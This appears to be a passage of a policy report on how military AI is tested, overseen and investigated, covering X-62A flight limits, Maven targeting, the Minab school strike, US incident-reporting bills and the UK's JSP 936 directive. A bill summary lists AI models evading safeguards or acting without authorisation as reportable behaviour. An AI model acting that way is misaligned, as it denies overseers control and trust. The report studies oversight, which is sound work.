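| 10 seconds | 99% | 1% |
| 5 seconds | 92% | 8% |
| 2 seconds | 63% | 37% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

A pilot would notice nothing while far from the line, but one who kept flying toward it would feel the aircraft turn more and more firmly. The pilot would regain control after steering away.

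In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points over five flights, with pilots who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, as required. In another it had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 as successes. An overshoot that small hardly matters at 4 g, but engineers would need to allow for it if the limit were the most the aircraft or pilot could withstand.

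The method is mathematically proven to keep the aircraft within its limits, but the proof treats the aircraft as a single point flying with no wind. The flights were needed to show that the method also works on a real aircraft, and they showed this only with a human at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had used related software to supervise a neural network, but on a simulated X-62A.

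Such software is also limited to rules that engineers can express as a number a computer can work out from the aircraft's state, such as its height or its distance from a line. It would be able to keep the loitering munition described earlier inside its search box. It would not stop the munition from diving on a fuel tanker inside the box, because no simple formula separates tankers from missile launchers.

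### Live targets and ordinary F-16s

In August 2026, the Air Force revealed two sets of X-62A tests from April. In the first, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). They made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), says that the second set included an agent from an outside developer and improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set.

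The official account does not give the number of failed attempts. Even if there were none, 27 successes would support a claim of only about 89% reliability at 95% confidence. If the intercepts within each flight were so alike that the Air Force had only eight independent trials, the figure would fall to about 69%. The tests were meant to show that the technology works at all, and 27 intercepts are plenty for that but far too few to show that it works reliably.

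The account also omits how often the safety rules or the pilot overrode the AI. Suppose the AI completed every intercept, but the safety rules overrode it in five of them. The success rate would measure the AI and its safeguards together, and would not show the AI's own fault. The Air Force needs a count of interventions before it can judge whether an agent is ready to fly with less protection.

A second programme, VENOM, has moved the tests to ordinary F-16s. Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US forces, reported that engineers had modified six at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The work followed the same order as on the X-62A. Simulations began in 2024 with one-on-one fights and later moved to two against two, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. AFMC's *VENOM program progresses to piloted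 flights, autonomy tests* describes months of ground tests, followed by flights in June 2026 to check that the modified jets were safe. An AI agent first controlled one of the jets in July.

A human pilot handles the takeoff and can move between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA (2026) says the kit works without changes to the jet's core software, which should make it easier to fit to more aircraft. DARPA plans to use the jets to test several agents and then groups of aircraft. Its programme manager at the time, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of war.

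### What a good result leaves open

A training jet on a planned sortie does not adapt as an enemy would. A hostile pilot who knew about the infrared sensor might hide in cloud or release flares. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The April flights addressed the lack of real sensors, but nothing in the official account suggests that they addressed the other two gaps. Testers can and should play a cunning enemy, but they will mostly use tricks they already know, while a real enemy can watch what works and change tactics over months.

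Isolation creates a similar problem with data. A sandbox usually holds copies of old reports, while a working headquarters gets reports that arrive late, contradict each other or come in unexpected formats. Stanley (2026), the head of CDAO, told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon can offer companies operational data at scale and the chance to "test and refine systems in live environments". That would make the evidence more realistic, but a mistake in a live environment can affect operations, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

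One compromise is to send the summariser a copy of each morning's reports and keep its summaries from the planners. Experts could then compare the summaries with what the planners learned from the originals. The data would be live and the risk small, provided the reports were copied over a one-way link. But the test would not show what planners do with a bad summary, because they would never see one.

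Communications are also hard to reproduce, because the X-62A carries both the AI and the safety pilot, who can take over even if every radio fails. An uncrewed jet's supervisor may lose contact just when the jet needs correcting. The next phase of the X-62A's upgrade will add modern data links, according to Kohler, so the Air Force could start to test AI with a jammed or broken connection. Engineers can also simulate poor networks on the ground, as the Pentagon's planned evaluation harness would, but they can test only the failures they think to include.

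The people in these tests are also unusual. A safety pilot is a trained test pilot whose main task is to watch the AI during a flight planned in detail. DARPA wants combat pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, possibly under fire. How quickly a safety pilot notices a fault is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a combat pilot would. The supply officer's performance in the sandbox is weak evidence for the same reason, since the officer can spend ten minutes checking a summary there but may have thirty seconds during an attack.

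This matters more as the Air Force moves to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Four of the first aircraft are in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. They can carry software limits like those on the X-62A, but they have no safety pilot aboard to take the controls.

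## Tracing errors: Patriot, naval drone boats and Maven

An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot who can describe afterwards what the AI did. If it attacks the wrong target, investigators must rely on the records that somebody decided in advance to keep. Traceability, one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, depends on those decisions. Investigators have had mixed success tracing errors involving the Patriot air-defence system in 2003, the US Navy's drone boats in 2025, and American targeting in Iran in 2026.

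### Following one false identification back

Suppose the vehicle finder draws a box around an ambulance in a drone's video and labels it "armoured vehicle". An analyst forwards the detection, and an officer orders artillery fire. To explain the error fully, an inquiry needs seven records: the sensor input, the model version, the confidence score, what the analyst saw and did, the training data, the test results, and the approval to use the model.

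The investigators start with the raw video. At 14:07 dust hides the ambulance's red cross, but the cross is visible ten seconds earlier. A unit that saved only still images of the boxes would have lost those ten seconds. Keeping everything would have cost little, because at 5 megabits per second a 20-hour patrol takes up

5 × 72,000 / 8 = 45,000 megabytes, or 45 gigabytes.

The unit was updating the finder that week, so some of its computers ran version 14 and others version 15. The log shows that this one ran version 15. When the investigators rerun the saved frame, both versions classify the ambulance as an armoured vehicle, version 14 with a confidence of 0.74 and version 15 with 0.91. The logged score is also 0.91, which is good evidence that the rerun reproduces what happened. If the logged score were 0.55, the investigators would have to find what else had differed, such as the image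 compression, before they could trust the rerun.

The screen log shows that the analyst saw the box without its score and forwarded it after four seconds, without zooming in. Without this log, the investigators would have only the analyst's memory, and someone who usually zooms in may sincerely remember doing so this time.

The air force's contract lets the investigators see version 15's training data, which contain 40,000 armoured vehicles and 12 ambulances, all of them clean. This suggests, but does not prove, that dust caused the error. Engineers can test the idea by editing the dust out of the frame. If the label then changes to "ambulance", but stays the same when they edit out the trees instead, dust is probably the cause.

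According to the test record, every ambulance in the trials had a visible red cross, so the finder was working outside its operating envelope. The approval allowed units to use it for strikes only if an analyst confirmed each box with a second sensor, and this unit had stopped making that check. The inquiry has found several causes, each of which someone can fix.

Suppose the log had left out both the version and the score. The investigators would still have the video and know what the analyst did, but they could not tell which of two candidate models had been running. Each model would have its own training data, test results and approval, and the investigators could not use these records to explain the error with any certainty. If the unit had deleted the video, the inquiry would have stopped even sooner, because there would be nothing to rerun. The Pentagon's manual on AI calls for test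 plans to track model versions, but investigators also need to know which version was running on the day of the error.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three aircrew, as Fox News reported. Patriot's software used fixed rules written by engineers, not a learned model. The case is still relevant to AI because a computer classified what the radar detected, and the Patriot crew had very little time to question the result.

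The fullest public account by an official body is the summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in Iraq, not aircraft, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, and the system exchanged coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them. In the two fatal incidents, the system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

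Several safeguards that might have corrected these classifications were weak. The coded identification system, Mode IV, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Data links between air-defence systems were also poor, so a battery often could not check its own radar picture against another radar's. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

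Those numbers explain how a rare error can still be a serious problem. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, and testers would need about 61,000 clean flights to rule out a higher rate at the usual 95% confidence level. (Many sorties probably never came near a battery, so the rate for aircraft that did was higher.) But because there were so few real missiles, the two aircraft made up

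2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

of the targets that Patriot engaged. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. Its study looked at human performance, at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air and missile defence centre, to complement the Army's own board of inquiry.

The Defense Science Board could not fully explain the incidents, which also included one in which an American aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. It found complex chains of events and "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Engineers can read fixed rules line by line, unlike a learned model, but this does not make up for missing data about an event. The board also needed records to confirm Patriot's successes. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counted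 all nine missiles as destroyed. The board counted eight, because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth a probable success.

By contrast, test evidence of the identification problem had existed for years. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's independent test office, said that tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air-defence systems tried to tell friend from foe. Fixing them "clearly was not a priority", he said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The board was puzzled that the weakness had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Better records would not have helped much here, because people already knew about the fault and had not repaired it.

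The board recommended repairing Mode IV, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and improving the links between air-defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The public summary does not record which of these changes the Army had already made. Even with more control, an operator with only seconds to react may approve targets by reflex, as with the missile-defence guns described earlier. The board expected future wars to mix missile attacks with heavy air traffic, so the new displays and data links matter at least as much as the authority to reject a target.

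### The drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy ran a test off California to show its leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone boats.

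A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

The public explanation of both accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of them, who told Reuters that software failures had combined with human error. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

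OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an automatically written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the accidents to AI malfunctions because the boats navigate and make decisions by themselves. That is a reasonable way to sort incidents, but it reveals little about the cause. A message lost between two programs is an ordinary software fault, and Reuters' account does not establish that a learned model made an error.

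Faults between suppliers' products are especially hard to trace, because each company may log only its own part. Suppose the autonomy software logs a "stop" command at 10:00:03 and the boat logs its arrival at 10:00:05. If the clocks agree, the link delayed the command by two seconds, but if the boat's clock is two seconds fast, the command arrived at once and the fault lies in the boat. Unless somebody synchronises the clocks before the test, each supplier could honestly blame the other. That job naturally falls to whoever brings the companies together, which here was the government.

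After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controlled some of the boats. The Pentagon did not answer questions about why. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and Reuters did not report that the company's software had caused either accident.

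The Navy office that bought the boats also came under review because of a series of setbacks, and sources said the Pentagon might restructure it or shut it down. The Navy had dismissed the office's head about two months before Reuters published its story, after the Navy's inspector general upheld a complaint against him, so his dismissal should not be attributed to the accidents. The negotiated defence bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published in December 2026 has a section headed "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels".

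Tests are supposed to find faults, so two accidents without serious injuries are no scandal in a test programme. An accident off California is also much better than one in a war. But the Navy gets the full benefit only if investigators establish the cause and the engineers on every team learn about it.

### Maven, from 80% accuracy to 1,000 targets a day

Project Maven, the drone-footage effort, began in 2017. A week after combat trials began, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse on scenes unlike the desert ones that dominated its training data. The tests may have used different objects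 and footage, so the lower figure does not show that Maven deteriorated. Both Maven figures also describe old models, so they are poor evidence about the current ones.

Maven now supplies detections to a much larger platform, the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Models find possible targets in live video and mark them with yellow boxes. A user checks the label, selects the target, and compares the aircraft or other weapons available by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects, all in the same program. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English and help them look for patterns in thousands of detections.

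The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

A thousand targets a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone spent on each, because planners can prepare target lists months in advance and many people can work at once. If 20 people each worked 12 hours that day on nothing else, they could give every target about 14 minutes. CSIS reports that in exercises, a cell of about 20 people using the system matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

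CSIS believes that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour, partly because people still validate the AI's labels. Kane and Chaudhry are less confident, arguing that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match its use of AI, and that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to defer too much. The published comparisons measure speed and staff numbers, so they do not settle the disagreement. To settle it, the Pentagon would have to publish how often users rejected wrong labels and how often they let them through.

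Combining data also makes errors harder to trace. In 2024, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources. A target might depend on a box the model drew on this morning's video, a radio intercept from last week and a database entry from years ago. If the target turns out to be wrong, the model version and confidence score explain only the box. Investigators also need to know which other sources supported the target, how old each one was, and whether the user could see its age.

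### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike, and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. Two sources gave Reuters (2026) the same possible explanation. In WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, people briefed on the findings said that Central Command had relied on coordinates based on outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

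The military then opened a formal investigation that included interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. Investigators reportedly submitted their work in April. But Egypt Independent (2026) reported that more than four months after the strike, lawmakers complained that neither Congress nor the public had received the findings.

None of these reported findings establishes that AI played any part, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes its role as unclear. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped to identify targets and choose weapons in the same campaign, but this does not show that Maven selected, ranked or even displayed the school as a target. Outdated data do not settle whether AI was involved, because an old database entry could mislead a planner using a paper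 map as easily as one using software that displayed the entry.

Investigators could settle the question with fairly ordinary records: the date of the last image used for the target's entry, the name of the person who last confirmed the entry, and a list of the programs that handled it before the launch. If Maven was one of those programs, they would also need to know what it showed its users.

Some critics see the failure as mainly human. Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon who worked in its centre for preventing civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly rely on outdated imagery, but that the first image of a target is only the start of a targeter's work. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to WBHM, the secretary of defense had drastically cut back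 the office that Congress created to prevent such mistakes.

Checking the age of the data might catch an error that was already in a target list, but testing a model's accuracy would not. For example, software could block any target whose latest image was more than 90 days old until an analyst had looked at a new one. If 5% of 1,000 targets had images that old, analysts would have 50 to recheck.

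### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

Investigating an error does little good if other units never hear about it. The GAO reports that a branch of CDAO plans to gather and share lessons from responsible-AI tools and practices, but that is not the same as collecting error reports. In 2026, members of Congress made several proposals for collecting them.

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text from May would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the programme the first of its kind and finds some of its details vague. The programme would cover events that caused harm or foreseeably could have. It would also cover cases where an AI system operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits, or seriously degraded a mission's performance or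 reliability, in real use or a realistic test.

The programme would also cover exploitable weaknesses. The secretary of defense would have to require "prompt" reports to a single designated official, who would sort them by whether they needed a response across the department, within one programme or locally. The protection for good-faith reports would cover troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors. The secretary would give Congress a yearly summary from 2027 to 2031.

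The attack on the ambulance would clearly count as an incident. So would an attack that the officer called off at the last moment, because it could foreseeably have caused serious harm. The capsized support boat would count too, if its software met the legal definition of AI. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But the history of Patriot's identification codes shows that officials can know about a fault for years without repairing it. Section 1501 addresses this only in part. Its rule about confirming fixes before further use would apply only to incidents that need a department-wide response. Those incidents would also require a written plan of correction. For an incident within a single programme, the secretary would coordinate whatever response seemed appropriate.

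The yearly summary would include the number of reports but would not have to include how often people used each system. If a writing assistant generated 40 reports from two million uses and a targeting tool generated four from 2,000, the targeting tool would have fewer reports but 100 times the rate of reported incidents. The count can also rise because staff become more willing to report incidents, so Congress would need to know about both usage and reporting habits to interpret it.

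Two Senate bills focus on suppliers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June. She and Senator Jim Banks proposed the other, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which is the October bill mentioned earlier. Vincent describes its terms.

| | House section 1501 | Gillibrand bill | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
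|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Troops, staff, contractors and subcontractors | Suppliers of advanced general-purpose or other large models | Suppliers with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions |
| What they report | Harm, near misses, breaches of approved limits, poor performance, exploitable weaknesses | Stolen models, foreign intrusion, poisoned data, serious vulnerabilities, worrying model behaviour | National security incidents such as stolen models, serious vulnerabilities, worrying model behaviour |
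| Who receives it | One official whom the secretary designates | Under secretary for research and engineering; the secretary then informs other offices and Congress | The Pentagon |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours or seven days, depending on the incident | 72 hours or seven days, depending on the incident |

"Worrying behaviour" includes evading safeguards and acting without authorisation. Suppliers are often best placed to notice it, because they see their models in many settings outside the armed forces. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would also require suppliers to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

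Neither Senate bill would likely require the vehicle finder's supplier to report the attack on the ambulance, because the finder is a specialised model and mistaking one vehicle for another is a different problem from theft or evasion. But under another provision of the June bill, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that an AI system kept logs and other records good enough for an investigation before the Pentagon could use it to support lethal targeting. The official could adjust this requirement "as appropriate to the application", which leaves some room to accept thin records.

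The House programme would work well only with that provision, because Section 1501 calls for a way to share relevant logs quickly but would not require anyone to create them. An investigator with a strong right of access could still find that the unit never recorded the model version.

### What the December defence bill contains

The House and Senate versions of the defence bill released on 8 December still differ in places, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither the Senate Armed Services Committee's announcement nor any heading in the House bill's title on research and testing mentions incident reporting, although one heading covers a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems.

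Negotiators may still have kept the incident programme, because the May text had placed it in a different title, on cyberspace. Several other proposals from the same subcommittee text survived in some form, including the regional test hubs mentioned earlier and a list of test facilities. Their survival is only weak evidence that the incident programme survived too, since they are about sharing facilities and would not require anyone in the Pentagon to report mistakes.

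## The United Kingdom's directive on dependable AI, and Japan's guidelines

The UK Ministry of Defence has collected most of its AI requirements in one document, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It covers everything from personnel software to weapons, at every stage from the first idea to disposal. It requires much the same evidence as the American rules, but each part of the ministry decides how much evidence is enough, and only projects with higher ethical risks have to go to senior officials or ministers.

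### What staff must do and what they should do

Joint Service Publications set policy for the ministry and all the armed forces, so JSP 936 has the same standing as the Pentagon's internal directives. Part 1, dated November 2024, contains the directive and uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to consider and apply as far as they can.

The directive covers systems such as software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that help commanders plan, and language models used in human resources. It excludes search engines and predictive text. It also excludes common office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, but only if the risk from their output is low. Staff therefore have to judge the risk of a Copilot summary before they know whether the directive applies to it.

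New projects must meet the requirements from the start, while staff should make older AI comply as far as possible. A team that cannot meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk, a process the directive calls "tailoring". No particular official has to approve the departure, though the whole project may go to someone more senior if its risk rating is higher. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is stricter, since only the deputy secretary of defense can waive its senior reviews.

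The cover note softens "must" further by calling the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It tells organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. This was probably sensible for a ministry with many AI projects already under way. But it means a team can miss a compulsory requirement for some time and still be following the policy as the ministry describes it, and the directive lists no penalties.

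Two provisions are firmer. Staff must not adopt AI if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. They must also halt a system that is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk until they can manage the risk.

### From ethical principles to a risk rating

The directive builds on five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022 and describes as closely aligned with NATO's:

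- Human-centricity: staff assess the system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- Responsibility: identified humans answer for what the system does and have defined means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who work with the system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible look for unintended biases and harms and reduce them.
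- Reliability: staff can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Suppose an Army headquarters receives 2,000 intelligence reports a day. About 20 are important, and the analysts have time to read 200 closely. A duty officer now skims the reports and picks the 200. The headquarters wants a model to rank all 2,000 instead, so that analysts can start at the top. The model would not aim any weapon, but if it ranked a warning of an ambush 1,500th, the analysts might not read it until after the attack.

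The team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start and repeat it whenever a material change to the project could alter the risk. It must identify everyone the tool could affect, including soldiers who rely on warnings and civilians described in the reports. *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a set of discussion cards for project teams, prompts them to describe how a system might fail, who would be affected, how people might misuse it and what would happen if nobody used it. The last question is useful for this team because a tired duty officer working without the tool can also miss warnings.

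The team then rates the risk by its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committees on joint requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that owns the project, which may delegate the decision |

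The approval level depends on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose a team first rates the ranking tool as a major risk because soldiers could die if it ranked a warning too low. The team then adds a safeguard under which an analyst will read 100 randomly chosen low-ranked reports every day. It now rates the risk as moderate, so the decision stays within the Army. This method rewards good safeguards, but it also lets a team avoid outside review by assuming that a safeguard works before anyone has tested it.

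Outsiders can see who approves a severe risk, but they would struggle to check the rating itself because the assessment guidance is in Part 2 of the directive, a toolkit. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the discussion cards, describes the toolkit as unavailable to the general public, though this may change.

The directive also specifically mentions AI in "kinetic effects", which broadly means weapons, and AI in novel or contentious uses. A team must refer such a project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, but only if the ethical risk is high enough that someone at the top of the department must be responsible for it.

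### The evidence file for the ranking tool

Once it has a rating, the team has to build up evidence throughout the tool's life. The main items divide as follows.

| Part of the file | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Ethical risk assessment; legal advice | For major risks and above, a record of why the team chose AI over existing technology |
| Requirements | Hazard analysis; description of the operating context; performance targets | An explanation of how tests will show that the tool meets each requirement |
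| Data | Separate training, test and verification sets; a record of where all data came from | Verification data collected separately from the training data, with edge cases |
| Testing | Tests across the operating envelope; safe behaviour outside it; tests of old and new behaviour after each update | Evidence that the tests were sufficient |
| Use | Monitoring of performance and conditions; labels on products made with AI | Extra expert checks where AI supports important or risky decisions |
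| Suppliers | Evidence of competence; arguments for trusting third-party software | Contract terms on access to data, algorithms and models |

The directive sets no pass mark for the ranking tool. But because the tool would replace a duty officer, the team must consider whether the officer's standard is still acceptable. If it is, the team may be able to argue that the tool is "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as good overall.

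To compare the tool with the duty officer, experts read all 40,000 reports from 20 past days and mark 400 as important. The duty officer had included 340 of these (85%) in the daily selections of 200. The tool includes 368 (92%), so it is better overall. The results change when the team separates the translated reports from the rest.

| Important reports | Duty officer | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 360 written in English | 306 (85%) | 342 (95%) |
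| 40 translated into English | 34 (85%) | 26 (65%) |
| All 400 | 340 (85%) | 368 (92%) |

The tool is much worse than the officer at spotting important translated reports, perhaps because they use unusual phrasing. If many of these reports come from local people, the headquarters would hear less from the civilians it is supposed to protect. An overall comparison would miss this, but the directive separately requires an analysis of data and models for unwanted bias that could cause harm. The team could leave translated reports to the duty officer, which would raise the total to 342 + 34 = 376, or 94%.

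The developers must not have trained or tuned the tool on data from those 20 days. Like the Pentagon's manual on AI, the directive requires separate datasets for training, tuning and independent verification. It calls the tuning dataset "test data".

The directive's split between "must" and "should" is surprising in places. The team must test the tool across its operating envelope, which the directive calls the operational design domain. But the directive only recommends evidence that those tests were sufficient, even though this is the core of any assurance case. The risk owner must still judge whether the evidence is adequate, and could reject the tool if the team hasn't shown that its testing was sufficient.

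Part 1 also does not expressly require logs of individual outputs. If the tool ranked a warning too low, an inquiry would need that morning's ranking and the version of the model that produced it. The team must control versions of the data that influence the tool, and internal policies, whose names the ministry removed before publication, may also require logs.

The directive's labelling rule requires any document or image that staff develop with the help of AI to state this clearly, so a briefing that analysts write from the tool's top 200 reports arguably needs a label. A freedom-of-information request showed that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). This does not breach the directive, which requires labels but not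 a central register. Without a register, though, the ministry would find it hard to tell whether staff are using the labels.

### System cards and the handbook for industry

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance on AI across the ministry, published a handbook to help developers and suppliers produce this evidence. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's account, describes the handbook's main templates. One is the model card, a short document on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits, which the team updates as the model changes. For the ranking tool, it would record the 95% for reports in English and the 65% for translated ones.

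A system card covers the system that contains the model, and the environment it runs in. Here it would include the cut-off of 200 reports, the network, and the arrangement for translated reports. Suppose the headquarters loses half its analysts and can read only the top 100. The model card would still be accurate, because nobody has changed the model, but more of the important reports would go unread. The team can record the change and reassess the risk in the system card.

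The handbook also sets out steps for starting a project, gathering evidence, testing, deploying and monitoring. For each step, it recommends activities and evidence and shows when a development team should take a problem to someone more senior. Suppliers are meant to repeat the process as risks change. The handbook's material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

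Suppliers may not want to fill in the cards completely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* describes a related method and acknowledges that it depends on companies that may be reluctant to share everything they know about a system. In October 2025, however, the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI developed within the ministry. He was replying to a question about transparency and testing requirements in private contracts, and his reply is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

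The directive gives staff less help in meeting that standard than the minister's answer suggests. It requires a team to have confidence in a bought model and to document where its training data came from, but says only that the team's contract "should" consider access to data and algorithms. If the headquarters buys the ranking tool without securing that access, it could have to give the ministry evidence it has no right to obtain. The team may then have to set up extra tests of its own, as the directive anticipates, or give up the tool. Reforming British defence contracts might close this gap.

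### The accountable officers and their 2025 report

Each main organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that the organisation's AI projects have appropriate assurance. The organisation's executive board must send the second permanent under secretary an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. If a research laboratory built the ranking tool and handed it to the Army, the laboratory's officer would have to check that the Army had people ready to take responsibility for it, and the Army's officer would have to understand and accept the risk.

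Project teams and their technical experts do the testing and certification, not these officers. The directive only recommends an independent ethics check, for large or ethically risky projects and for teams that regularly produce AI. Project owners must tell the officer about projects of "medium or high risk", categories that do not appear on the directive's five-level scale.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' statements. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer, including the three armed services, the ministry's police force and the nuclear-weapons company AWE. The ministry had a toolkit for ethical risk assessment and an ethics advisory panel, which had met ten times and included members from inside and outside defence. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had built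 the directive into their existing assurance processes.

The report calls the work "formative". Every statement identified a shortage of qualified people, which the report calls the most significant challenge. Organisations also needed more consistent contract terms and were still working out how to turn general policy into advice for particular uses of AI. Larger organisations wanted dedicated staff to support their officer, because experts had been helping alongside their main jobs. Outside help may also be hard to find. A briefing paper from Imperial College London found that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

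The report reads more like an account of preparations than an audit. It concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it does not say how many AI systems the ministry has, how many fall under each risk rating, how many went to ministers or whether anyone halted one. An organisation with 50 projects rated minor could have written the same reassuring conclusion as one with 50 rated severe. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. Publishing the missing figures would answer some of the complaint about secrecy without revealing what any system does.

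### Requirements without a measure

In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a study of the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936. They carried out a structured interpretive review of the directive's requirements and grouped the difficulties into eight areas, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how organisations manage evidence, how people interact with AI, and ethics. A review of requirements can show where teams are likely to have difficulty, but not how often they do. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises the study.

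Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a sound foundation for governance, but think it needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to work well. The officers had reached much the same view about guidance and skills in their report eight months earlier.

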